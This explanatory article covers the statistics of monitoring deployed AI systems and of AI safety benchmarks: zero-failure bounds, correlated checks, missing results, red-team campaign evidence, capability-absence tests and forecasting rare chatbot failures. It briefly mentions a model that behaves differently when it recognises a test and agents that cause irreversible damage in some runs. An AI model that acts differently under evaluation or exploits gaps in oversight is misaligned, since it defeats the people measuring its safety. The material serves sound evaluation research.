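# How few checks and missing tests limit the monitoring of deployed AI systems

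## What a few checks can show, and what missing tests leave unknown

Post-deployment monitoring measures an artificial intelligence (AI) system after people have begun to use it. Developers usually test a system before release under conditions they control, while monitoring covers its use with real users, roads, patients or job applicants. It ranges from a single audit to logs that a company reads every day. The basic unit of monitoring is the check, which is one observation of the system that somebody scores as a failure or not. A check can be a prompt that a tester sends to a chatbot, a mile that a driverless car covers, a face that a police camera scans, or a firm that an inspector visits. The system's failure rate is the share of uses, under stated conditions, in which it does the harmful thing the checkers are looking for.

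Checks take time and money, so there are usually few of them compared with the number of uses, and some systems never get any. A regulator then has to work out how much a few checks can establish about the failure rate, and what anyone can conclude about the part that nobody checked. Surgeons, border inspectors and epidemiologists needed most of the mathematics for this before AI evaluators did.

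In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), a survey of the practice. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. (They report over 250 attendees, though their figures for the three workshops, 33, 26 and 157, add up to 216.) From this material they identified six kinds of monitoring, ranging from checking whether a system still works as intended to measuring its effects on society.

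Rao and colleagues found that validated monitoring methods are still at an early stage. Practitioners had no trusted standards to monitor against, and often did not know which quantities to measure. One attendee complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their own monitoring results. Ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs with, often arrives late, costs a lot or does not exist. Nobody had settled how often to monitor. These findings come from expert testimony that the researchers collected and sorted. The testimony is good evidence that practitioners run into these problems, but it does not show how many deployed systems suffer from them.

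### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses and that an evaluator makes *n* checks. Assume for now that each check is a random draw from all the uses, that the checks are independent of one another, and that a check which meets a failure always registers it. A single check then comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*. Independent probabilities multiply, so all *n* checks come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure, which is the detection probability, is whatever remains:

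1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system fails in 1% of uses, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, so an evaluator will find none more than a third of the time. For a failure rate *p*, we can find the number of checks *n* that gives a 95% chance of at least one failure by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and rounding *n* up.

| Failure rate | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that 300 checks show a failure | Failures a day at a million uses |
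|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% | 100 |

Detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks. In a large service, a failure that affects a hundred people a day is very unlikely to show up in a test of 300 prompts.

The same equation also works backwards. An evaluator has made *n* checks and seen no failures; which failure rates can she still not rule out? By convention she rejects any rate at which so clean a run would turn up less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is nearly −*p*, which gives the approximation

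*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the zero-failure bound, better known in medicine as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They recommend it for *n* above 30, though even at 20 cases it gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. They were writing for fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. In the published series of gallbladder and appendix operations they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The bound on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients in the series.

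After 300 checks with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If people use the service a million times a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, and the clean checks cannot show where in that range it lies.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* raises an objection to the rule, warning that a 95% upper bound looks cautious but can backfire when someone uses it in a further prediction or decision. For example, a company that staffs its complaints desk for 10,000 failures a day is treating the upper bound as a forecast. The Bayesian alternative is to write down what one believed about the rate beforehand (the prior), update it on the 300 clean checks, and use the whole resulting distribution. But the answer then depends on the prior, even when the prior is supposed to express ignorance. A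 prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1 in 302, or some 3,300 failures a day. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. The paper recommends an informative prior, built from what is already known about similar cases. That seems right for someone making their own decision. It is harder in regulation, where the developer often has the most background knowledge and where a bound that depends only on the number of checks leaves less to argue about.

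Everything above assumes that *n* is fixed in advance. Stopping rules, which matter whenever a tester uses the results so far to decide whether to continue, need separate treatment. So does the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two particular failure rates predict the same clean run.

### Short lists, related checks and checks that miss

An inspector often faces a list instead of an endless stream of uses. Say that a register holds 1,000 AI systems, that 10 of them are faulty, and that the inspector picks 50 at random. She does not inspect the same system twice, so each pick slightly changes the odds for the next, and the hypergeometric distribution takes the place of the simple power. The chance that a random sample of 50 misses all ten faulty systems is

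(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991) ≈ 0.60

so she finds a faulty one about 40% of the time. More often than not, a programme of fifty inspections would end with a clean report on a register that contains ten bad systems.

Inspectors of imported plants have used this calculation for years. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), published under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), the treaty under which countries agree on how to check shipments for pests, lists the sample sizes needed for a 95% chance of finding an infestation of 1%: 95 units from a lot of 100, 258 from 1,000 and 294 from 10,000. For larger lots, the number levels off just below 300. A regulator that inspects 5% of every list of systems is therefore much more likely to find a fault on a long list than on a short one. If 1% of systems are faulty, the chance of finding one is 5% on a list of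 100, about 40% on a list of 1,000 and over 99% on a list of 10,000. If only one system among 1,000 is faulty, the regulator needs 950 inspections for a 95% chance of finding it.

The assumption AI evaluators break most often is that their checks are independent. Ten rewordings of one dangerous request count as ten checks, but if the model refuses the first, it will probably refuse the rest. The usual correction is survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect. For groups of *m* checks whose results have a within-group correlation ρ, it equals 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent checks that would carry as much information. For 300 checks in 30 groups of 10, with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the effective sample size is about 107. It would be 300 if ρ were 0, and 30 if ρ were 1, because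 each group would then carry only as much information as a single check.

In teaching experiments, where the groups are classes of students, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20, though the full range is very wide. Rewordings of a prompt may well be more alike than students in a class, so a value of 0.2 may be reasonable. Grouping also affects measurements on language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the uncertainty of Anthropic models' scores twice, once as if all questions were independent and once allowing for the groups. On DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages of text, allowing for the groups made the margin of error 3.05 times as large. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the 9,600 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.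 The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on a third test, so the size of the correction has to be measured for each test. In July 2026, *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, still described a literature that largely reports scores without error bars.

Estimating ρ requires some failures, so a clean run can't supply an estimate. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that when a survey records no events, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined. Their agency then uses the raw number of people in the sample and has an official review the figure before publication. Doing the same with the 300 grouped checks would restore the 1% bound, which is generous because it ignores the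 grouping. An evaluator who wants to allow for the grouping has to get ρ from another source, such as an earlier test that the system did fail. With 107 effective checks, the bound becomes 2.8%, or 28,000 failures a day in the service with a million uses.

Even that is a rule of thumb, because Kish's formula concerns the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. The beta-binomial distribution, in which the failure rate varies from group to group, gives that chance directly. With the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 1.8%. The IPPC considers this method ideal for pests that cluster, but says inspectors seldom know the degree of clustering, which the calculation requires. If the checks within each group were perfect copies of one another, the bound would be 9.5%. So when 300 checks find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate could be anywhere from 1%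 to 9.5%, depending on a correlation that can't be estimated from those results.

The last assumption to drop is that a check always catches the failure in front of it. A grader may overlook a subtly harmful answer, or an inspector may read the wrong file. Call the chance that a check reports a failure that is really there its sensitivity, *s*. The detection probability becomes

1 − (1 − *sp*)^*n*

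and the zero-failure bound grows from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*). With a sensitivity of 80%, which IPPC uses as an example, 299 checks find a 1% failure rate 91% of the time instead of 95%, and restoring the 95% takes 373 checks. With a sensitivity of one half it takes 598. This is affordable as long as the misses are haphazard. If the grader is blind to one whole type of failure, *s* is zero for that type, and no number of further checks will find it. The lack of ground truth that practitioners described to Rao and colleagues does damage here too, since without reliable correct answers nobody can measure *s*.

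### Choosing what to check

All of these formulas depend on random selection. In simple random sampling, chance alone decides which systems or uses are selected, and every one on the list is equally likely to be picked. IPPC calls picking "arbitrarily" by hand haphazard sampling and warns that it can introduce unconscious bias. Random selection lets inspectors draw conclusions about everything on the list, including the items they didn't check.

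A random sample can still include too few checks from small groups. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations are in Welsh, 300 random checks will include about 15 Welsh ones. If none of the 15 fails, the failure rate in Welsh is bounded at 18%, which is too loose to be of much use. A stratified sample divides the uses into groups and draws at random within each. With 150 checks in Welsh and 150 in the other languages, each rate is bounded at about 2% if no check fails. To combine the two into an overall rate, the evaluator has to know each group's true share of use and weight its rate accordingly.

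Risk-targeted selection checks where the inspector expects trouble, such as a vendor with past complaints or prompts that broke the previous model. It is usually the best way to find faults on a small budget, but the results can't be used to estimate how many systems are faulty overall. If a well-informed inspector found all 10 faulty systems in the register of 1,000 with only 50 visits, a fifth of the systems she visited would fail, which would wrongly suggest that the register holds 200 faulty systems. A clean result is just as hard to extend, since it could mean that the systems are sound or that the inspector suspected the wrong ones. IPPC accepts targeted sampling where the sole aim is to find a pest, but rejects any probability statement about the whole shipment based on it. The standard also forbids inspectors to repeat a properly conducted sample in the hope of a different answer.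 An inspector can instead give riskier systems a higher but known chance of selection, leave every system some chance, and then weight the results back to the full list.

### Results that nobody has

Missing results come in several forms, and more checks of the same kind do not fix them. The least serious is the untested case, because the evaluator knows how many there are. The system is on the list, but the test run crashed, the firm refused entry, or a hospital never sent in the outcome.

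Having no checks on a group is worse than having only a few. If no children appear in the data, there are zero failures in zero checks, and the failure rate for children could be anything from 0 to 100%. One participant in the NIST workshops wanted to know who was actually using a system, whether children, the elderly or doctors, because that changes the stakes.

Incident reports alone can't give a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how many times the system was used. Twelve reports could come from a thousand uses or from ten million. Italy had a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. By 6 April 2020, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections there had died, but this figure was too high as an overall death rate because most infected people had never been tested. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated that the death rate among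 everyone infected could be at most 8.6%.

Some systems are missing from the sampling frame, the list from which checks are drawn. Rao and colleagues report that employers do not know which AI tools their staff use on personal accounts and devices. They also report that it is hard to track open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which the developer cannot recall. Random selection from the list cannot correct for the systems it omits, and the number of those systems is unknown.

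Evaluators can bound the effect of untested cases by counting them all first as passes and then as failures. Suppose they test 900 of 1,000 cases and find 9 failures, a rate of 1% among the tested cases. The overall failure rate is 0.9% (9 in 1,000) if all 100 untested cases would have passed, and 10.9% (109 in 1,000) if all would have failed. The gap between these worst-case bounds always equals the share of cases that are missing, here ten percentage points, so it would be just as wide with ten times as many cases and a tenth still missing. A margin of error does not include this uncertainty, because it covers only random sampling variation among the tested cases.

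When most results are missing, the bounds rule out almost nothing. Manski and Molinari studied places where officials had tested 0.5% of the population (Illinois), 1.7% (New York) and 1.2% (Italy). Without assumptions about the untested, the possible infection rates in Illinois spanned at least 99.5 percentage points. They then assumed that the untested were no more likely to be infected than the tested, which they considered credible because doctors were mostly testing people with symptoms or known contacts. They also allowed for faulty tests, supposing that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. The range for Illinois shrank to between 0.1% and 51.7%, which is still very wide, but a modest assumption had ruled out almost half of the possible rates.

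Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the reason they are missing is related to the result they would have shown. The Illinois tests are an example, and knowing the direction of that relationship helped there. Applied to the 1,000 cases, the same assumption, that the untested fail no more often than the tested, narrows the range from 0.9–10.9% to 0.9–1.0%. For AI systems the direction may well be the opposite. A vendor who chooses which products to submit will hold back the weak ones, and a test run may crash because the system was misbehaving. If the untested cases fail at least as often as the tested ones, the overall rate lies between 1.0% and 10.9%, which is barely narrower than the range without any assumption. Anyone who reports the 1% from the tested cases as the rate for all 1,000 is assuming, usually without saying so, that the missing 100 fail at the same rate.

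Testing a random sample of the missing cases narrows the range far more than extending the test elsewhere. Suppose the evaluators pick 50 of the 100 untested cases at random, get a result for every one, and find no failures. The calculation for finite lists then gives 95% confidence that at most 4 of the other 50 would fail, which lowers the upper end of the range from 10.9% to 1.3%.

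## Safety benchmarks on which a model never fails

A safety benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of prompts, often requests for something harmful, with a rule for scoring the answers. Some models complete the whole set without giving a harmful answer. The zero-failure bound then puts an upper limit on the model's failure rate on prompts of that kind, but anyone deciding whether to release the model also wants to know how much this result should change their view of its safety.

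Kaur (2026) offers a way to calculate this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, and Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and Kaur treats benchmarks as one form of it. Kaur thinks benchmarks give good evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones, so some critics have overcorrected in concluding that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, and easy to check, but the harm rates that go into it are assumptions.

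### How far a clean run moves the odds

Suppose the model gives harmful answers at one of two rates: a higher rate *p_u*, which would make it unsafe, or a lower rate *p_s*, which would be acceptable. If the *n* prompts are independent, all of them come out clean with probability (1 − *p_u*)^*n* at the higher rate and (1 − *p_s*)^*n* at the lower one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a clean run:

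[(1 − *p_u*)/(1 − *p_s*)]^*n*

The odds of the higher rate after the clean run equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 means the clean run was about as likely under either rate, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on 0.1% of such requests has a 59% chance of completing all 520 without a failure, and a model that fails on 0.05% has a 77% chance. (Kaur halves the rate because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports claim most often.) The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is therefore 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should, after a run with no failures, lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

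The same benchmark is much more informative if the rates are 1% and 0.5%. In that case, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model has the higher rate, 458 cut them tenfold, and the full 520 cut them nearly fourteenfold. For small rates, cutting the odds by a factor of *k* takes about ln *k* / (*p_u* − *p_s*) clean prompts.

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
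|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How large a cut is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Release is then the better choice only if the odds of the unsafe rate are at most 1 to 100. A regulator who starts from even odds needs the figures in the last column.

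All of these numbers depend on the two failure rates being compared. If a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts is compared with one that never fails, 520 prompts without a failure give a likelihood ratio of 0.59. If the alternative fails on 0.09% of prompts, the ratio is 0.95. A likelihood ratio therefore means little unless the developer also reports the two rates. Even the model treated as "safe" in the first row of the table gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 200.

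Kaur then asks when a clean run stops being informative. Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 roughly independent prompts, and that a clean run is informative only if it at least halves the odds. Under those assumptions, no clean run can certify safety for a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, but the 100,000 is a budget that could grow, and a million prompts would lower the limit to about 1.4 in a million. Writing that many independent prompts about one dangerous subject may be harder than paying to run them. Kaur does not claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the limit, because nobody has good measurements of the rates. For any category that does, Kaur recommends requiring another kind of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

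### When one harmful answer outweighs a clean run

If one of the 520 prompts draws a harmful answer, that doubles the odds of the higher rate, because a harmful answer is twice as likely at that rate as at the lower one. The 519 clean answers partly offset this. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the combined result multiplies the odds by 1.54, a larger change than a clean run, which would multiply them by 0.77. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, one failure multiplies the odds by 1.95 and a clean run by 0.97.

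A test with no harms and a test with one observed harm carry equal weight at what Kaur calls the crossing rate, which is about 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.7 in 100,000 for 100,000 prompts. The observed harm is stronger evidence below that rate and weaker evidence above it, a point Kaur emphasizes in answering the critics.

The second half of that result is less striking than it sounds. At a rate of 1%, a tester expects about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, and at 0.5% between two and three. A single failure therefore favors the lower rate, and cuts the odds of the higher rate almost sevenfold. A clean run cuts them fourteenfold, which is hardly surprising, since both results favor the lower rate and the clean run has one fewer failure. By Kaur's formula, a single failure counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. The higher rate must therefore be between 0.13%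 and 0.27% for a clean run of 520 prompts to outweigh a failure that counts against the model.

The comparison also changes if the question is whether the model can produce a dangerous output at all. One reproducible dangerous output nearly settles this. If the testers' procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, finding such an output multiplies the odds that the model can produce one by 100. A run with no dangerous outputs barely changes those odds, however many prompts it includes.

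### Why attack success is the wrong figure to report

Red teamers often run campaigns in which each attempt builds on the last, rather than working through a fixed list of prompts. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced something harmful. Kaur's formula also covers campaigns if its two harm rates are replaced by *q*₁, the chance that the campaign draws harmful output from an unsafe model, and *q*₀, the chance that it draws harmful output from an acceptable one.

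If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models (*q*₁) and 10% of the time against acceptable ones (*q*₀), one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Matching that with AdvBench-style prompts, which succeed at rates of 0.1% and 0.05% respectively, would take about 4,400 clean answers. If *q*₀ were also 90%, a failed campaign would not change the odds at all. With *q*₀ at 85%, five failed campaigns would together cut them less than eightfold. All three campaigns have the same *q*₁, so that rate alone isn't enough to decide which is worth running. Kaur invented these rates to show the structure and did not measure them on any published procedure.

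Kaur builds here on *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the conditions for an attack success rate to count as a measurement of a system's safety. As Kaur reads it, the paper found that comparisons between systems rarely meet these conditions.

Using the better formula requires measuring *q*₁ and *q*₀. To measure *q*₁, testers need a model they know has the dangerous capability, so they can see how often their procedure brings it out. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never publish the result. An earlier theoretical paper, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), tried to relate its own measure of test sensitivity to published tests of OpenAI's o1 model and concluded that such rates are hard to infer from real evaluations. Measuring *q*₀ is even harder, because it requires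 a model that everybody agrees is acceptable.

Adaptive probing also changes what counts as a trial. If an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each on the answer to the one before, all hundred make up one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed, carrying nothing over from the first. Kaur expects evaluators to get this count wrong in their own favour more than any other part of the framework.

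### Eight test suites and 9,089 real queries

Kaur applied the arithmetic in an audit of eight widely used evaluation suites, without using a model. Kaur took the number of prompts in each suite, assumed the same harm rate for all of them, and calculated what a result could show. The chances of a clean run on five of the suites are as follows.

| Suite | Prompts | Clean run if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
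|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8% | 78% | 98% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4% | 73% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2% | 67% | 96% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect a model with a harm rate of 1% at least 95% of the time, but none is large enough to do so at a rate of 0.1%.

Developers also use benchmarks to claim that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes many more prompts to show. Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons for each setting, with one model failing 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, and counted how often a standard significance test detected the difference. The test detected it in 15% of comparisons with XSTest, 23% with AdvBench and 59% with SafetyBench. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. For a harm as common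 as 8%, half of the suites reach that 80% chance.

Two of the suites do not try to draw out harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The version of SafetyBench that Kaur counts is a Chinese subset whose builders had already removed items with highly sensitive keywords. SafetyBench, the largest suite named and the one with the best figures, would therefore record no harmful answers even from a dangerous model. Kaur justifies putting all the suites on one scale by noting that developers cite them for the same kind of claim. That is a fair criticism of the developers, but the audit then shows only what a test of a given size could do. It does not rank the benchmarks or provide evidence about how safe any model is.

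A large benchmark does not help if users send different kinds of prompts from those it contains. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) formalize this in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. Tasks drawn independently at random from one distribution support conclusions about that distribution, regardless of the model's internals, but provide no guarantee about any other. In the worst case, testing *m* unrelated kinds of use takes *m* times as many checks as testing one. If the kinds overlap enough, evaluators can draw tasks from a single mixture and reweight the results, and the number of checks then grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

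To see how far benchmarks are from real use, Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, first using words and word pairs, then using a neural network that places sentences of similar meaning close together. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and user messages was less than a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055.

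Most people who write to a chatbot are not asking for anything harmful, so such a gap was to be expected. Kaur also measured the distance between whole collections. AdvBench and HarmBench were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, about as far from each other as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur describes the two benchmarks as covering a narrow and partly redundant region, but these distances do not fit that description well.

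The comparison shows that the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary traffic, which is all Kaur claims. They might still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Nobody can check, because as far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of real attacks exists. Kaur would rather see one built than another bigger benchmark. NIST favours public red-teaming competitions, in which people attack real models and defences, as a way to get closer to actual adversaries. It has helped to analyse the data from a large one. Although contestants' attacks are still a substitute for real ones, they are probably a better substitute than a fixed list.

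An evaluator also needs the model to fail about as often on the test prompts as on real ones. Similar wording doesn't guarantee this, because a model can answer two similar prompts differently. The failure rate among harmful requests also has a different denominator from the rate among all uses. Zero failures on AdvBench put an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate for such requests. If one use in a thousand contained a harmful request, and AdvBench represented those requests fairly, the model would fail at most about six times per million uses. AdvBench doesn't measure how often harmful requests occur or establish that its prompts represent them fairly.

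### When a capability can be called absent

Developers often want to make the stronger claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often assume that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it shows no sign of in tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi asked how many trials are needed to justify that assumption in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

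An evaluator can use a one-sided hypothesis test to check whether a model lacks a capability. She picks a threshold rate, runs *n* independent trials and counts the successes, meaning the trials in which the model shows the capability. She may call the capability absent, in the sense of rarer than the threshold, only if so few successes would be very unlikely were the true rate equal to the threshold.

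An evaluator needs 299 trials without a failure to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that a model's failure rate is below 1%. Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would miss this standard 26% of the time by failing at least once. If the evaluator decides beforehand to allow one failure, the test needs 473 trials, but the same model misses the standard only 8% of the time.

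Testing many capabilities requires still more trials. Suppose a model has 20 dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and an evaluator tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one capability absent is 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply two standard corrections. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, which in this example raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 597. They also derive a sequential version of the test that recalculates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once it passes a preset limit. When the capability is absent, this version saves up to 40% of the trials on average.

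When they applied these tools to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their own policy claims. This agrees with Kaur's conclusion about rare harms, although the two methods differ in purpose. The hypothesis test limits how often an evaluator will wrongly declare a capability absent, and can be used without estimating beforehand how likely the capability was. Kaur's likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change an evaluator's opinion, which requires a second rate for comparison. For example, 299 clean trials are just enough to pass the test at a 1% threshold, and they reduce the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 4.5.

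The UK's AI Security Institute accepts arguments from inability for systems with low enough capability, but says that confidence in these arguments should fall as test results approach the threshold for concern. That seems right, because a small error in the trials or the scoring can reverse the conclusion when results are close to the threshold.

Neither method can support a claim that a model never fails, because all its errors could lie in a small set of inputs that the tests do not reach. For example, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs made of 40 yes-or-no digits. If a system fails on 1,000 of them, a tester who picks at random needs about a billion tries to expect one failure. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing the tests cleverly does not solve this problem in general, even for simple logical circuits of limited size. A guarantee has to draw on some knowledge of the system's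 internals.

### Related prompts and changing scores

Kaur's formula and the test for absence both assume independent trials, but benchmark authors often produce prompts from a modest number of templates. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts fell into 52 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Under a beta-binomial model, a clean run would then cut the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% about sixfold, instead of fourteenfold. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which developers state the correlation, "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", but after a clean run they can give only the upper bound.

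Repeating a prompt is another way to inflate the count. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. The failure rate per prompt was 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from what Anthropic published. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%. In nine disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact total. None of the nine described how the trials depended on one another.

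Repeating a test is still useful when a model's behaviour varies from run to run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, on 20 tasks. The most capable model did irreversible damage on only one task, and only in some runs, so a single audit missed it 84% of the time. If the runs are independent, it takes 18 runs of that task to have a 95% chance of finding the damage, and those runs don't test whether the model would do damage on a task outside the 20.

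More prompts cannot fix every violation of these assumptions. For example, if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its answers in the test do not show how it behaves with users. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare harms in fewer trials than the formula requires. If someone showed that they can, the limit of 1.4 in 100,000 would change.

Both methods also need a fixed scoring rule, since the rule determines what counts as a harm and therefore the rate. Kaur sees an opportunity in this, because a stricter rule can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose a model gives complete instructions for something dangerous once in 100,000 prompts and partial instructions once in 1,000. A judge who also counts partial instructions can halve the odds with 1,386 clean prompts instead of 138,629. But those odds are now about partial instructions, and they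 bear on complete ones only if a model that sometimes gives complete instructions also gives partial ones more often, which evaluators would have to show separately.

A count of refusals is also a weak measure of safety, because a model may refuse most requests and still give usable help on the few it answers. For this reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge, resistance to attack and severity of harm separately. Severity alone is not enough either, because it can be scored only on the answers the model gives.

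Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a failure before they see the answers. If they see one borderline answer among 520 and then decide it was harmless, they change the result from one failure to none. The likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 0.1% against 0.05% then falls from 1.54 to 0.77, so the same 520 answers now count in the model's favour. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories and decision criteria in advance.

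## Forecasting rare chatbot failures from a small test

Finding no failures on a safety benchmark gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, partly because testers record only whether each answer was harmful. A prompt that would draw a harmful answer once in a hundred tries usually gets the same mark as one that would do so once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences in probability to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. Eight of the ten researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team tested the company's 2024 Claude models.

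### How the forecast works

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour the tester is looking for. A tester can measure *p* by sending the query many times and counting the bad answers. Someone who can read the model's output probabilities can instead calculate the chance of one particular answer without sampling. This takes much less computation and works for much smaller probabilities. If a hundred answers are all clean, the tester can conclude only that *p* is probably below 3%, while someone using the output probabilities can detect a *p* of one in a million.

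The tester measures *p* for every query in the test set and converts it to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

A higher *p* gives a higher score. One in a million becomes −2.63, one in a hundred becomes −1.53 and one half becomes 0.37.

Next, she takes the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the top 1/1,000 of all queries, the second highest for the top 2/1,000, and so on. She plots the logarithm of each share against the score and fits a straight line through the ten points by least squares:

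log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

If she expects *n* queries in deployment, she extends the line until the share is 1/*n*. The score at that point, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, is her forecast for the riskiest query, and she reverses the conversion to get a probability.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. If the scores follow a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Here that factor is two-thirds, because the exponent goes from −6 to −4.

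| Queries | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A test with one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest fails about 1.7% of the time, and thousands of others each add a small chance of failure. If they all follow the same line, there is roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure when each of the 100,000 queries is answered once. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk.

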